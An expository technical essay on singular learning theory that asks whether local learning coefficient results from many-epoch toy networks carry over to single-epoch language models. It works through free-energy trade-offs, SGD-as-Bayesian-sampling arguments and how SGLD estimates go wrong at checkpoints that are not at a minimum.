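# Do learning-coefficient findings from many-epoch toy models carry over to single-epoch language models?

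## The learning coefficient and the two ways of training

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures how freely those parameters can vary near their trained values while the network's errors stay almost the same. A lower value means more freedom. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with students and collaborators since around 2001. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to individual trained networks and proposed a way to estimate it at the scale of modern deep learning.

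The best-known findings about the LLC come from small networks that trained on the same examples many times, until their error on those examples was almost zero. Language models train on most of their text about once, and their developers usually stop training while the loss, a measure of the model's errors, is still falling. The findings from small networks may therefore not hold for language models.

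The question matters in practice because some researchers want to use the LLC and related quantities to monitor what large models learn. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that two networks can fit the same data through different internal mechanisms. Testing them on more data from the same source won't reveal the difference, but they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A quantity that changed when the mechanism changed would be useful, especially if developers could measure it during training, when they can still intervene. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus launched a nonprofit called Resolution in 2026, which hopes that singular learning theory as a whole, not just the LLC, will show when to intervene in training. In early 2024, Timaeus had listed whether the theory's predictions hold for realistic models among its main uncertainties.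 Levine still describes work on tracking the LLC through training as limited to relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

### From loss to volume

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. In the loss landscape, each setting of the network's parameters is a location and the loss there is its height, so the landscape has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the network downhill in small steps. The training loss is the average over the training examples, while the population loss is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a property of the population loss.

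Singular learning theory usually expresses that loss through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities p are from the true probabilities q. It is the average of log(q/p) over data from q, and it is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 60 per cent, the divergence is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. The population loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data, so the two have the same valleys.

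Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions. A small step in any direction must also change the predictions at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). The loss landscape then curves upward on all sides near its lowest point, like a bowl. A model that breaks either condition is singular, as neural networks routinely are. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician now at Resolution, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that these generic symmetries are the boring part. He finds the theory interesting because different solutions to the same task have different kinds and amounts of freedom to change the parameters without changing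 the outputs.

To measure that freedom, take a point w\* at the bottom of a valley, a small ball around it in which no point lies lower, and a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by less than ε. Lau and colleagues define the LLC by the way this volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero:

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the simplest cases. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, while in a singular model it can be much smaller. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description of where the good parameters lie. Watanabe's original coefficient concerns the lowest points of the whole landscape. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes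 that researchers rarely have access to these points, which makes the local version more practical.

Four losses in two parameters, u and v, illustrate what the exponent depends on. Each can arise from a model of fair coins. If the model assigns heads a probability of ½ + t, its divergence from the truth is approximately 2t² for small t, and the factor 2 does not affect λ.

Suppose a model has two coins with one parameter each, so that their probabilities of heads are ½ + u and ½ + v. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is u² + v². The points whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, the value for a regular model with two parameters.

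A single coin lands heads with probability ½ + u + v, and the loss is (u + v)². Only the sum u + v affects the coin, so the loss is zero along the whole line v = −u. On the square where u and v both run from −1 to 1, the points with loss at most ε form a strip around that line with area 4√ε − ε. For small ε this area scales as ε^½, so λ = ½, because one of the two parameters is redundant and adds nothing to the exponent.

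A coin with probability ½ + uv gives the loss u²v². Products like this occur wherever a network passes a signal through two weights in succession. The loss is zero on both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose arms widen toward the centre. Its area on the same square is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). As Levine also finds for this loss, the exponent is again ½, but the logarithm makes m = 2. Starting from the centre, changing either u or v alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it.

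Finally, two coins with probabilities ½ + u² and ½ + v² give u⁴ + v⁴. The minimum is now a single point, and the function increases in every direction from it. Writing u = ε^(1/4)·x and v = ε^(1/4)·y turns the condition u⁴ + v⁴ < ε into x⁴ + y⁴ < 1, so the area is √ε times a constant (about 3.71) and λ = ½. Both curvatures at the minimum are zero, so half the number of curved directions is 0, while half the number of directions that are not perfectly flat is 1. The LLC lies between these values because the function does increase away from the minimum, but very slowly at first.

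| Loss | λ | m | Low-loss area at ε = 0.01 | Low-loss area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| (u + v)² | ½ | 1 | 0.390 | 0.0399 |
| u²v² | ½ | 2 | 1.321 | 0.224 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | ½ | 1 | 0.371 | 0.0371 |

The whole square has area 4. Three of the losses have the same λ, but at these tolerances the area where the loss is within tolerance is several times larger for u²v² than for the other two. The coefficient describes how fast this area shrinks as the tolerance decreases, not how large it is at any given tolerance.

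Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, use a geometric rule that confirms these values without integration. One plots each term uᵃvᵇ of the loss as the point (a, b) and forms the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ. Both u²v² and u⁴ + v⁴ give δ = 2, so λ = ½. Applying the rule directly to (u + v)² gives the wrong value, λ = 1. Treating u + v as a single variable first gives δ = 2 and the correct value, λ = ½. Exact calculation needs this much care even with two parameters. For large networks, researchers instead estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near a checkpoint (a saved state of the network).

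The definition also takes the limit as the tolerance ε goes to zero, but any measurement uses a nonzero tolerance. For example, the loss u² + v²/10,000 curves in both directions, so λ = 1. On the square, the second term never exceeds 0.0001, so at tolerances well above that, the low-loss region is nearly the strip |u| < √ε, whose area shrinks like √ε. Measuring only at those tolerances would give λ = ½, even with correct arithmetic.

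### Many epochs and one pass

A standard many-epoch experiment uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. The full table has p² entries, or 9,409 if, for example, p = 97. The experimenter trains a network on part of the table and withholds the rest. If the training part is 40 per cent, it holds about 3,760 examples, and a run of 20,000 steps that uses all of them at each step shows the network every example 20,000 times. Levine writes that the network typically fits its training examples early but gets the withheld sums right only much later, and abruptly. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The setting is convenient because the table is the whole population, so one can compute the population loss exactly, and because a perfect solution exists.

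In pretraining, the main stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The run usually ends when the planned computation runs out, rather than when the loss stops falling. Nobody knows the lowest loss the network could reach, and researchers can only estimate the population loss from samples. Pretraining is also only approximately single-pass, because large text collections contain copies and developers may repeat sources they consider especially good. The average number of passes (tokens processed divided by distinct tokens available) can therefore be close to one while some passages recur many times.

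### Four differences that usually travel together

Comparisons between many-epoch and single-epoch training tend to change four things at once that an experimenter could vary separately. The most visible is repetition. The loss on an example the network hasn't seen before is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, but by the thousandth repeat the loss may be low because the network has memorised the answer. Repetition can therefore open a gap between the training loss and the population loss, and grokking begins with such a gap. A strictly single-pass run has no fixed set of examples for the network to fit early and generalise from late, although other kinds of abrupt learning remain possible.

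Distance from a minimum is separate from data repetition, although the two often go together. A toy network can train on fresh sums from the whole table at every step until its loss is near the lowest possible value, and a language model can stop early after fifty passes over a small corpus. The distance matters because the definition of the LLC requires w\* to be a local minimum of the population loss. Levine explains the difficulty at saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The volume of points below the tolerance ε does not shrink to zero there as ε does, so it has no exponent of the required kind.

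The learning rate, meaning the size of the training steps, also affects where a run ends up. The noise in small-batch gradient descent keeps the parameters moving above the valley floor. In a one-parameter valley with loss ½hw² and gradient noise of variance σ², the average height above the floor settles at about ησ²/4 for a small learning rate η. Halving the rate at the end of a run therefore roughly halves that height, even if the data repeat just as often. Lau and colleagues give some evidence that the learning rate matters for the LLC as well. When they trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, higher learning rates went with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. However, they compared the rates used for training and did not isolate the effect of the rate at the stopping point.

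Size refers to both the model and the data. More parameters make it harder to sample the neighbourhood of a checkpoint properly. Broader data may also hide plateaus in the loss. In the interview with Filan, Murfet guessed that while one structure inside a large model is stuck on a plateau, the model may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the overall loss keeps falling. He added that it was still unclear whether the sharp transitions of small models matter in very large ones.

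If an LLC result from modular addition does not appear in a language model, repetition is only one of four possible reasons. A result that does appear may still depend on a condition that the two runs happened to share.

### Three claims about the coefficient

Researchers make three claims for the LLC, and the evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The measurement claim is that the LLC estimate reflects a real property of the loss around a checkpoint. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this by comparing estimates with known values for deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinear step between them). They found good agreement up to 100 million parameters. They took the estimates at randomly generated exact solutions, so distance from a minimum could not affect the results. In principle, a network's training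 history is irrelevant to this claim, because two runs that reached identical parameters would have the same λ, however often each had seen its data. Repetition matters only if it changes the parameters that training reaches, or if the estimate reuses training examples. To carry the claim over to language models, one would have to show that the estimate still has a definite meaning at a checkpoint that has not reached a minimum.

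According to the marker claim, changes in the estimate coincide with changes in what the model computes. This can hold even if the measurement claim fails, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees too high still shows a rise in temperature. Murfet took roughly this position in 2024. He thought the absolute values for language models were most likely wrong, but was more confident that changes in them reflected something real. The claim needs independent evidence of an internal change, for example in the behaviour of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Researchers have already used refined versions of the LLC to track how these heads specialise during training, as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Model size is probably the main obstacle to transfer for this claim,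 because a single number for a whole model can blur many changes that overlap in time.

The preference claim, that training favours solutions with a lower learning coefficient, is the most ambitious. *Patterning* (2026) gives the Bayesian version, in which λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss receives the most posterior weight. The losses must be equal because the Bayesian account trades accuracy against complexity (to leading order, n times the loss against λ log n, for n examples). A network may well move to a higher λ if it gains enough accuracy, so a rising LLC during training does not refute the claim. A falling LLC does not establish it either, since the fall may be a by-product of something else that training does.

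Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way as Bayesian inference. A direct test would need at least two known solutions with about the same loss but different learning coefficients, and a count of how often training ends at each. Looking for such solutions is feasible in modular addition because the task is small enough for researchers to analyze the trained network in detail. In a language model, they would first have to find two competing solutions, then show that a small difference in loss did not determine which one training reached.

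## What the theory assumes and what single-pass training breaks

The preference claim comes from Bayesian statistics, where learning means reweighting. Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which spreads weight over all settings of the parameters, and multiplies the weight of each setting w by the probability that w gives to the data. The rescaled result is the posterior. If L_n(w) is the average loss on n examples, the multiplying factor is exp(−nL_n(w)). The local free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the total weight in a region, so a region with low free energy holds much of the posterior. Lau and colleagues give its value for a small ball around a minimum w\*:

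F_n = nL_n(w\*) + λ log n + smaller terms

The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second comes from the volume law that defines λ. With n examples, a point near w\* keeps an appreciable weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such points shrinks like (1/n)^λ, so its negative logarithm is λ log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) also includes the next term, −(m − 1) log log n. The remaining terms stay bounded as n grows.

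### How accuracy trades against the coefficient

Suppose solution A is simpler and solution B is more accurate. B's loss is lower by 0.01, but its coefficient is higher by 10. B's first term is therefore smaller than A's by 0.01n, and its second term is larger by 10 log n.

| Examples n | B's saving | B's extra cost | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | A |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 | A |
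| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | tie |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | B |

The preference switches near n = 9,100, and it switches abruptly because the weights are exponentials of the free energies. With 8,000 examples, A has about 19,000 times the weight of B, but with 10,000, B has about 2,700 times the weight of A. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the losses and learning coefficients (λ) of competing solutions in an actual network. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, so each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane. One solution arranges five arrows as a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth input, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5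 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it constrains three parameters that the pentagon leaves free (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and a bias), and each adds 0.5.

The loss is squared error, which is twice the negative log-likelihood apart from a constant, so half the loss gap, about 0.0103, enters the free energy. The two leading terms then balance near n = 1,000, where the smaller terms still matter. If the hexagon's region held twenty times as much prior weight as the pentagon's, its free energy would be lower by log 20, or about 3, and the switch would move to about n = 650. Murfet told Filan that this constant term was not negligible at the sample sizes of these experiments.

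The balance is very different for a language model. With n = 10^11 tokens, two solutions whose losses differ by 0.001 (a tenth of a per cent in the typical probability of the correct token) have first terms that differ by 100 million. Since log n is about 25, their coefficients would have to differ by about 4 million to offset that. A coefficient gap of 10 would outweigh the difference in loss only if the two losses agreed to within about 2.5 billionths.

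Counting each token as an independent sample is a simplification, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another. Chen and Murfet instead treat a whole context, the stretch of text that the model processes at once, as one independent sample. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, n falls to 10^8 and the loss gap per context rises to 1, so the first term is unchanged. But log n falls to about 18, which raises the required coefficient gap to about 5.4 million.

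λ can still matter in large models despite these thresholds. A network with a billion parameters could have a coefficient as high as 500 million, so the coefficients of two very different solutions might well differ by several million. But a tiny improvement in loss would outweigh a difference of ten or a thousand.

In modular addition, by contrast, the competing solutions all fit the training examples almost perfectly. With 3,760 training sums and two solutions whose training losses are both below 0.0001, the formula's first terms differ by less than 0.4, while a gap of 10 in λ contributes 82. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on λ. In language modelling, the competing solutions are not tied on loss in this way. Text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, and a model that is still improving can usually lower its loss by learning one more regularity.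 The competition is mostly between a simpler solution and a more accurate one, and at large n the formula favours the more accurate one.

### Which regime meets which assumption

The formula assumes the examples are independent draws from one source. Many-epoch experiments come close to this, but repeating examples adds no samples. After 20,000 passes over 3,760 sums, n is still 3,760. In a single-pass run, n grows with every batch. Fresh text fits the assumption about as well as a toy dataset does, apart from duplicates and the links between passages of the same document.

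Like the definition of λ, the formula requires w\* to be a local minimum of the population loss. This requirement causes problems in both regimes. Language model training usually stops before reaching such a minimum. Suppose a point in the ball has a loss 0.001 lower than the checkpoint's. With 10^11 examples, that point's likelihood factor is larger than the checkpoint's by a factor of e to the power of 100 million. The ball's free energy then reflects the lower point and is almost unaffected by the checkpoint.

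A memorising network can be at a minimum of the training loss and still be far from a minimum of the population loss. If a network has memorised 40 per cent of the addition table for p = 97 and assigns equal probability to every answer on the rest, its loss on the withheld sums is log 97, about 4.6, and its population loss is about 2.7. Cullen and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* by analysing the loss on a fixed dataset. The memorising solution can be a minimum of that loss, but its learning coefficient then describes the loss on the training set rather than on the whole addition table.

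Both regimes use stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) rather than computing a posterior. Whether this approximates a posterior closely enough is a separate question, discussed below.

Finally, the formula holds as n goes to infinity. Toy experiments have a few thousand examples, so log n is about 8, and the neglected terms can change the result, as they did for the pentagon and the hexagon. Language models have far more data, but the theory assumes the network stays fixed as n grows, and developers usually enlarge the network along with the dataset. A hundred billion tokens may be a large sample for a small network but a modest one for a network with a hundred billion parameters.

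The claim that the posterior gathers around the most singular of the best solutions depends on some stricter conditions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, lists two of them. The model must be able to reproduce the true distribution exactly, and the loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A model trained on modular addition can meet the first condition, but nobody expects a language model to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly. Even tiny ReLU networks can fail the second. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of the ones they studied is not analytic at the solutions with four arrows.

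### Sample size and training time

In the Bayesian account, learning progresses only as the number of training examples, n, increases. In practice, training also progresses with the number of optimisation steps. During a many-epoch run, n stays fixed as the steps accumulate, and so do the free energies of the competing solutions. A thousand further passes may give the network time to reach the generalising solution, but they don't change that solution's rank by free energy.

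Cullen and colleagues therefore use the coefficient to rank solutions that fit the training data about equally well, but attribute the timing of the move between them to the dynamics of optimisation. Grokking late in a run is thus not a Bayesian phase transition in the dataset size n. To observe such a transition in a many-epoch setting, an experimenter would train separate networks on datasets of different sizes, each until its loss stopped falling, and compare the solutions they reached.

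The idea that a language model's training curve can be read as a Bayesian learning curve, with the model moving to more complex solutions as data accumulate, is a hypothesis. It is most natural for a single-pass run, where the number of training steps and the amount of data seen grow together. Chen and colleagues hypothesized that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each abrupt change they saw in training. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training has no rigorous justification and serves as a prediction to test. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also describes the relation to ordinary training as conjectural.

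One reason for caution is that gradient descent may be unable to reach a distant solution with lower free energy. After a billion examples, Bayesian inference weighs every parameter setting against all of them. Gradient descent carries forward only one setting (and perhaps a few running averages) and adjusts it slightly with each batch, so where it can go next depends on where it already is.

### Gradient descent as a sampler

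The case for linking stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to Bayesian sampling starts from the noise in small-batch gradients, which makes the parameters jitter. If this noise had the right form, the parameters would eventually spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior weight. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is designed to produce this behavior by adding random noise of a chosen size to every step. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) describes ordinary SGD as the same scheme with a different source of noise.

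Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the ordinary noise in SGD is enough for it to sample approximately from the posterior. They assumed a constant learning rate, Gaussian gradient noise that is about the same everywhere near the minimum, steps small enough to treat as continuous motion, and a loss that curves upward in every direction. Under these assumptions, the parameters settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its spread grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so both can be chosen to bring it close to the posterior. In tests on linear and logistic regression, the distribution's shape closely matched the prediction.

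If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, their equations imply that the cloud matches a posterior for 2S/(ησ²) examples, where η is the learning rate and S is the batch size. For S = 100, σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, that is 20,000 examples, regardless of the training set's size. The optimiser's settings therefore determine how strongly the cloud favours low loss.

If this carried over to competing solutions, the learning rate would affect the choice between A and B. Lowering η from 0.03 to 0.02 would raise the effective number of examples from about 6,700 to 10,000 and shift the preference from A to B without any new data. The figure of 4 million for a language model would also be too high if the effective number is well below 10^11.

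But the derivation by Mandt and colleagues doesn't extend that far, for two reasons. First, it assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction. This is the regular case, in which λ is d/2 at every minimum, so the coefficient can't distinguish one solution from another. Second, the result is local. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, so a cloud that matches the posterior inside one valley doesn't show how the posterior divides its weight between valleys.

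Larsson removes part of this limitation by studying motion with Langevin noise along a connected set of zero-loss points, where there is no barrier to cross and the loss need not be bowl-shaped. One example is the loss u²v², which is zero on both axes. If the parameters start on the u-axis away from the crossing, the noise keeps pushing v slightly off zero. For a given nonzero v, the loss increases with the size of u, so the gradient pulls u toward zero. Averaged over the noise in v, this pull is proportional to 1/u, so it grows without limit near the crossing. The parameters drift to the crossing and stay there. The coefficient is ½ everywhere on the axes, including at the crossing, but the crossing has a higher multiplicity and therefore more low-loss volume around it.

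For general analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, in which the parameters move to more and more singular parts of the zero-loss set. This is the most direct theoretical support for the preference claim, but it fits many-epoch training better than single-pass training. The derivation assumes that the motion starts at zero loss, the dataset is fixed, the learning rate tends to zero, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. Larsson does not fully prove that the real motion converges to this limit, and asks whether a similar account could cover sets of points that are only near a minimum.

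Single-pass training weakens the sampling argument further. Mandt and colleagues divide a run into three stages: a search for a valley, a fairly direct descent into it, and a final stage in which noise dominates and the parameters begin to sample. They say that their assumptions often fail during the search and that little can be said about it in general. If a language model's loss is still falling steadily, its parameters as a whole have probably not reached the sampling stage.

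Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training. Each reduction narrows the distribution that the parameters are moving toward, so the distribution changes as they approach it. As the rate nears zero, the parameters move very little and settle close to where they already are.

Under the same assumptions, Mandt and colleagues also argue that no sampler of this family can produce more than one effectively independent draw per pass through the data. This limit allows many draws in a toy run with 20,000 passes but at most one in a single-pass run, which must also use part of its pass to reach the valley.

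Levine cites a more general link from Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent and many other optimisers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule. This makes the analogy more reasonable, but it does not show that a particular run ends in the regions with the most posterior weight. Cullen and colleagues, whose account of grokking relies on the analogy, list this missing connection as a limitation.

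### Where single-pass training is closer to the theory

In one respect, the theory fits single-epoch language models better than many-epoch toy models. λ is a property of the population loss, and single-pass training follows noisy but unbiased estimates of that loss's gradient because every example is new. Once examples repeat, the estimates are unbiased only for the gradient of the training loss.

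With fresh data, loss rather than λ also decides between the memorising and generalising solutions. On the 3,760 sums from the addition table used in training, the two solutions have the same loss, so λ decides between them. On 3,760 fresh draws from the whole table, the memorising solution's average loss would be about 2.7, which would make its first term more than 10,000 higher than the generalising solution's. Its λ would have to be about 1,250 lower to offset this.

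A language model can still memorise passages that recur in its corpus and contain two mechanisms that predict ordinary text equally well. These mechanisms would have equal population loss, not just equal training loss, so the free-energy comparison would apply to them as intended, provided the rest of the model had settled enough for the comparison to make sense.

### The objection about the limit

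Sceptics accept the mathematics but doubt that it adds much to our understanding of real networks. The idea that training tends to find broad regions of low loss is decades old and does not depend on singular learning theory. They argue that the theory's distinctive result concerns the limit of infinite data, where the posterior concentrates at special points such as the one where the zero lines of u²v² cross. Real training uses finite data, stores parameters with limited precision, and stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so in their view the limit yields no prediction that the older idea lacked. Some also consider the analytic assumption dangerous, because an analytic function's values on one small patch determine it everywhere, and real networks are not so rigid.

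The earlier example, u² + v²/10,000, shows why the amount of data matters. Its coefficient λ is 1, but this shows only at fine tolerances. With 100 examples, changing v by as much as 1 alters the total loss by only 0.01, so the posterior behaves as if λ were ½. With ten million examples, the same change alters the loss by 1,000, and the posterior reflects the true value. A language model has an enormous range of such directions, some of which matter only for very rare text. Its limiting coefficient may therefore depend on distinctions that could not be detected with any feasible amount of training.

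One defense of the LLC relies on neither the limit nor the posterior. Murfet told Filan that the LLC is meaningful even without a link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, because it describes how perturbing the weights changes the loss. If LLC measurements keep matching independently observed changes inside models, he expects the question of whether training follows the posterior to seem academic. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) takes this approach, estimating the LLC throughout training and comparing the estimates with changes in the models' structure and behavior.

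*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) makes the reply more formal by attaching a "local Bayesian model" to each checkpoint. Researchers place a Gaussian prior around the current parameters, sample from the resulting posterior, and use the samples to study the network at that point in training. Because they construct this posterior as a tool for studying the checkpoint, they need not assume that training sampled from it.

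Chen and Murfet treat the finite scale as useful. They argue, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that practical estimates are insensitive to the weakest patterns in the data and so describe a simplified version of the distribution. The inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, then also controls how much detail the estimates capture. Estimates at different inverse temperatures can therefore differ, and each can be correct for its level of detail.

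This defence protects the measurement and marker claims but not the preference claim, which still needs a link between training and the posterior, or some other mechanism such as Larsson's. It also makes the result depend on the sampler's settings, so two checkpoints are comparable only if a researcher can show that the same settings probe both in the same way.

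## Whether the estimate can be trusted away from a minimum

Every value of λ that researchers report for a trained transformer is an estimate. Like the definition of λ, the standard estimator requires the checkpoint to be a local minimum of the loss, but most language model checkpoints are not.

### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues start with a checkpoint w\* and a dataset of n examples, on which the average loss is L_n(w). They sample parameter settings near the checkpoint with probability proportional to

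exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²)

The factor nβ is the inverse temperature, and the localization γ acts like a spring that pulls the sampler back toward the checkpoint.

The samples come from SGLD (gradient descent with added noise), which starts at w\* and repeats the step

w → w + (a/2)·[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise

Here a is the step size, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance a in every direction. Early samples are still too close to the starting point, so the researchers discard them. They average the loss over the rest and compute

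λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*))

In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, the loss is ½hw², and the spring is very weak. The samples form a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh), so their average loss is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ = ½ for any curvature h. The same reasoning covers singular minima. When m = 1, the volume of points whose loss exceeds the minimum by about e is proportional to e^(λ−1), and the sampler weights these points by exp(−nβe). The average of e is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

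Watanabe proved that such an estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n if β = 1/log n. With a million examples, this makes nβ about 72,000. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* (2025), the local version of this result requires that the checkpoint have the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, that no equally low point nearby have a smaller coefficient, and that the neighbourhood have a definite boundary. A spring does not provide such a boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still approaches λ for suitable values of γ, but leave the proof to future work.

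### When the loss can still fall

Suppose training stops partway down the valley, at a checkpoint where w = 0. The loss relative to the checkpoint is gw + ½hw², where g is the remaining slope and h is the curvature. The valley floor is at w = −g/h, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint by δ = g²/(2h).

With a very weak spring, the samples gather around the floor instead of the checkpoint. Their average loss is 1/(2nβ) above the floor, which is 1/(2nβ) − δ relative to the checkpoint. Multiplying by nβ gives

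λ̂ = ½ − nβδ

If nβ = 30 and δ = 0.02, the estimate is −0.1. A true learning coefficient can't be negative, because the volume of parameters within a given loss tolerance can't grow as that tolerance shrinks. Lau and colleagues list distance from a minimum as one cause of negative estimates.

Away from a minimum, the estimate's error grows in proportion to nβ. At nβ = 72,000, the estimate drops by 1 if the loss can still fall by 0.000014. Small changes to the parameters of a language model partway through pretraining could easily lower its loss by ten or a hundred times that much. A smaller nβ reduces the error, but it also changes which features of the loss landscape affect the estimate.

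### How localization and short chains hide the error

A stronger spring keeps the sampler from reaching the valley floor. For a direction with curvature h, let s = h/(h + γ/nβ), which is close to 1 when the spring is weak and close to 0 when it dominates. The direction then contributes

s/2 − nβδ·s(2 − s)

to the estimate. The first term is the direction's proper share of ½, reduced by the spring. The second is the error from the remaining slope.

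Suppose we estimate the learning coefficient of a network with eleven parameters, using nβ = 30. The loss is already at its minimum along ten directions, each with curvature 10. Along the eleventh, the curvature is 0.01 and the loss can still fall by 0.5. At the minimum along all eleven directions, the true coefficient is 5.5.

| Localization γ | From the ten settled directions | From the falling direction | Estimate |
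|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −14.50 | −9.5 |
| 1 | 4.98 | −6.01 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 4.84 | −0.85 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 3.75 | −0.09 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | −0.01 | 1.1 |

The estimate is obviously wrong at γ = 0 and γ = 1 but looks plausible at γ = 10. Increasing γ to 100 strengthens the spring, which removes most of the remaining error but also suppresses part of the correct contribution from the settled directions. These two effects nearly cancel, so the estimate barely changes, and a researcher might mistake it for a stable measurement.

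A short chain has a similar effect. With no spring and a step size of 0.0001, the ten steep directions settle within a few hundred steps, but the shallow one needs tens of thousands. The estimate is about 4.2 after 2,000 steps, about −1.5 after 20,000, and eventually −9.5. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the loss levels off, which would expose the problem here. But the drift is easy to miss early on, because it lowers the estimate by about 0.8 over the first 2,000 steps, while random movement in the steep directions makes individual readings vary by about 2.2.

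Lau and colleagues note that a smaller step size or a shorter chain can prevent negative estimates but may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and that too large a γ can dominate the loss gradient. For problem cases, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. In an unconverged network, a longer chain also gives the sampler more time to reach points with lower loss.

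Discarding negative estimates doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments with the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings across each set of runs and removed negative estimates and divergent chains by hand. They report that these cases were too rare to change the curves. However, the error that makes some estimates negative can also lower an estimate from 300 to 200, and that estimate would stay in the data.

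At a saddle point, the loss curves downward in some directions. The sampler runs away along such a direction unless the spring is stronger than the size of the curvature times nβ. At exactly twice that threshold, the direction contributes −½ to the estimate, which cancels the contribution of one fully settled direction. A checkpoint with many such directions could therefore have a low estimate even if it lacks the kind of freedom that λ measures.

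### What the temperature changes

Even at a true minimum, the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the loss is quadratic, δ is zero and the formula reduces to

λ̂ = ½ Σ h/(h + γ/nβ)

where the sum runs over all directions. Directions with curvature well above γ/nβ contribute almost ½ each, and those well below it contribute almost nothing.

For example, with γ = 1 and three directions of curvature 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, the estimate is about 0.54 at nβ = 100, because it comes mostly from the steepest direction. It rises to about 1.04 at nβ = 100,000 and approaches the true value, 1.5, as nβ increases further. The two lower estimates are not sampling errors, since a perfect sampler would return them too.

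Raising nβ reduces the error from leaving out shallow directions but multiplies the error from any remaining slope. In the eleven-parameter network with no spring, raising nβ from 30 to 300 changes the estimate from −9.5 to −144.5. At a minimum of the loss, a researcher can keep both errors small by using a large nβ and a long chain, but no setting does this partway through training.

Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to a two-layer transformer language model with 3.3 million parameters, trained for a single epoch on about 5 billion tokens. They set γ = 100 and β = 1/log 100, the recommended value for a dataset of 100 examples. If n was also 100, nβ was about 22, whereas the same rule applied to all 5 million training contexts would give about 320,000. At nβ = 22, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute even half of what it should to the estimate.

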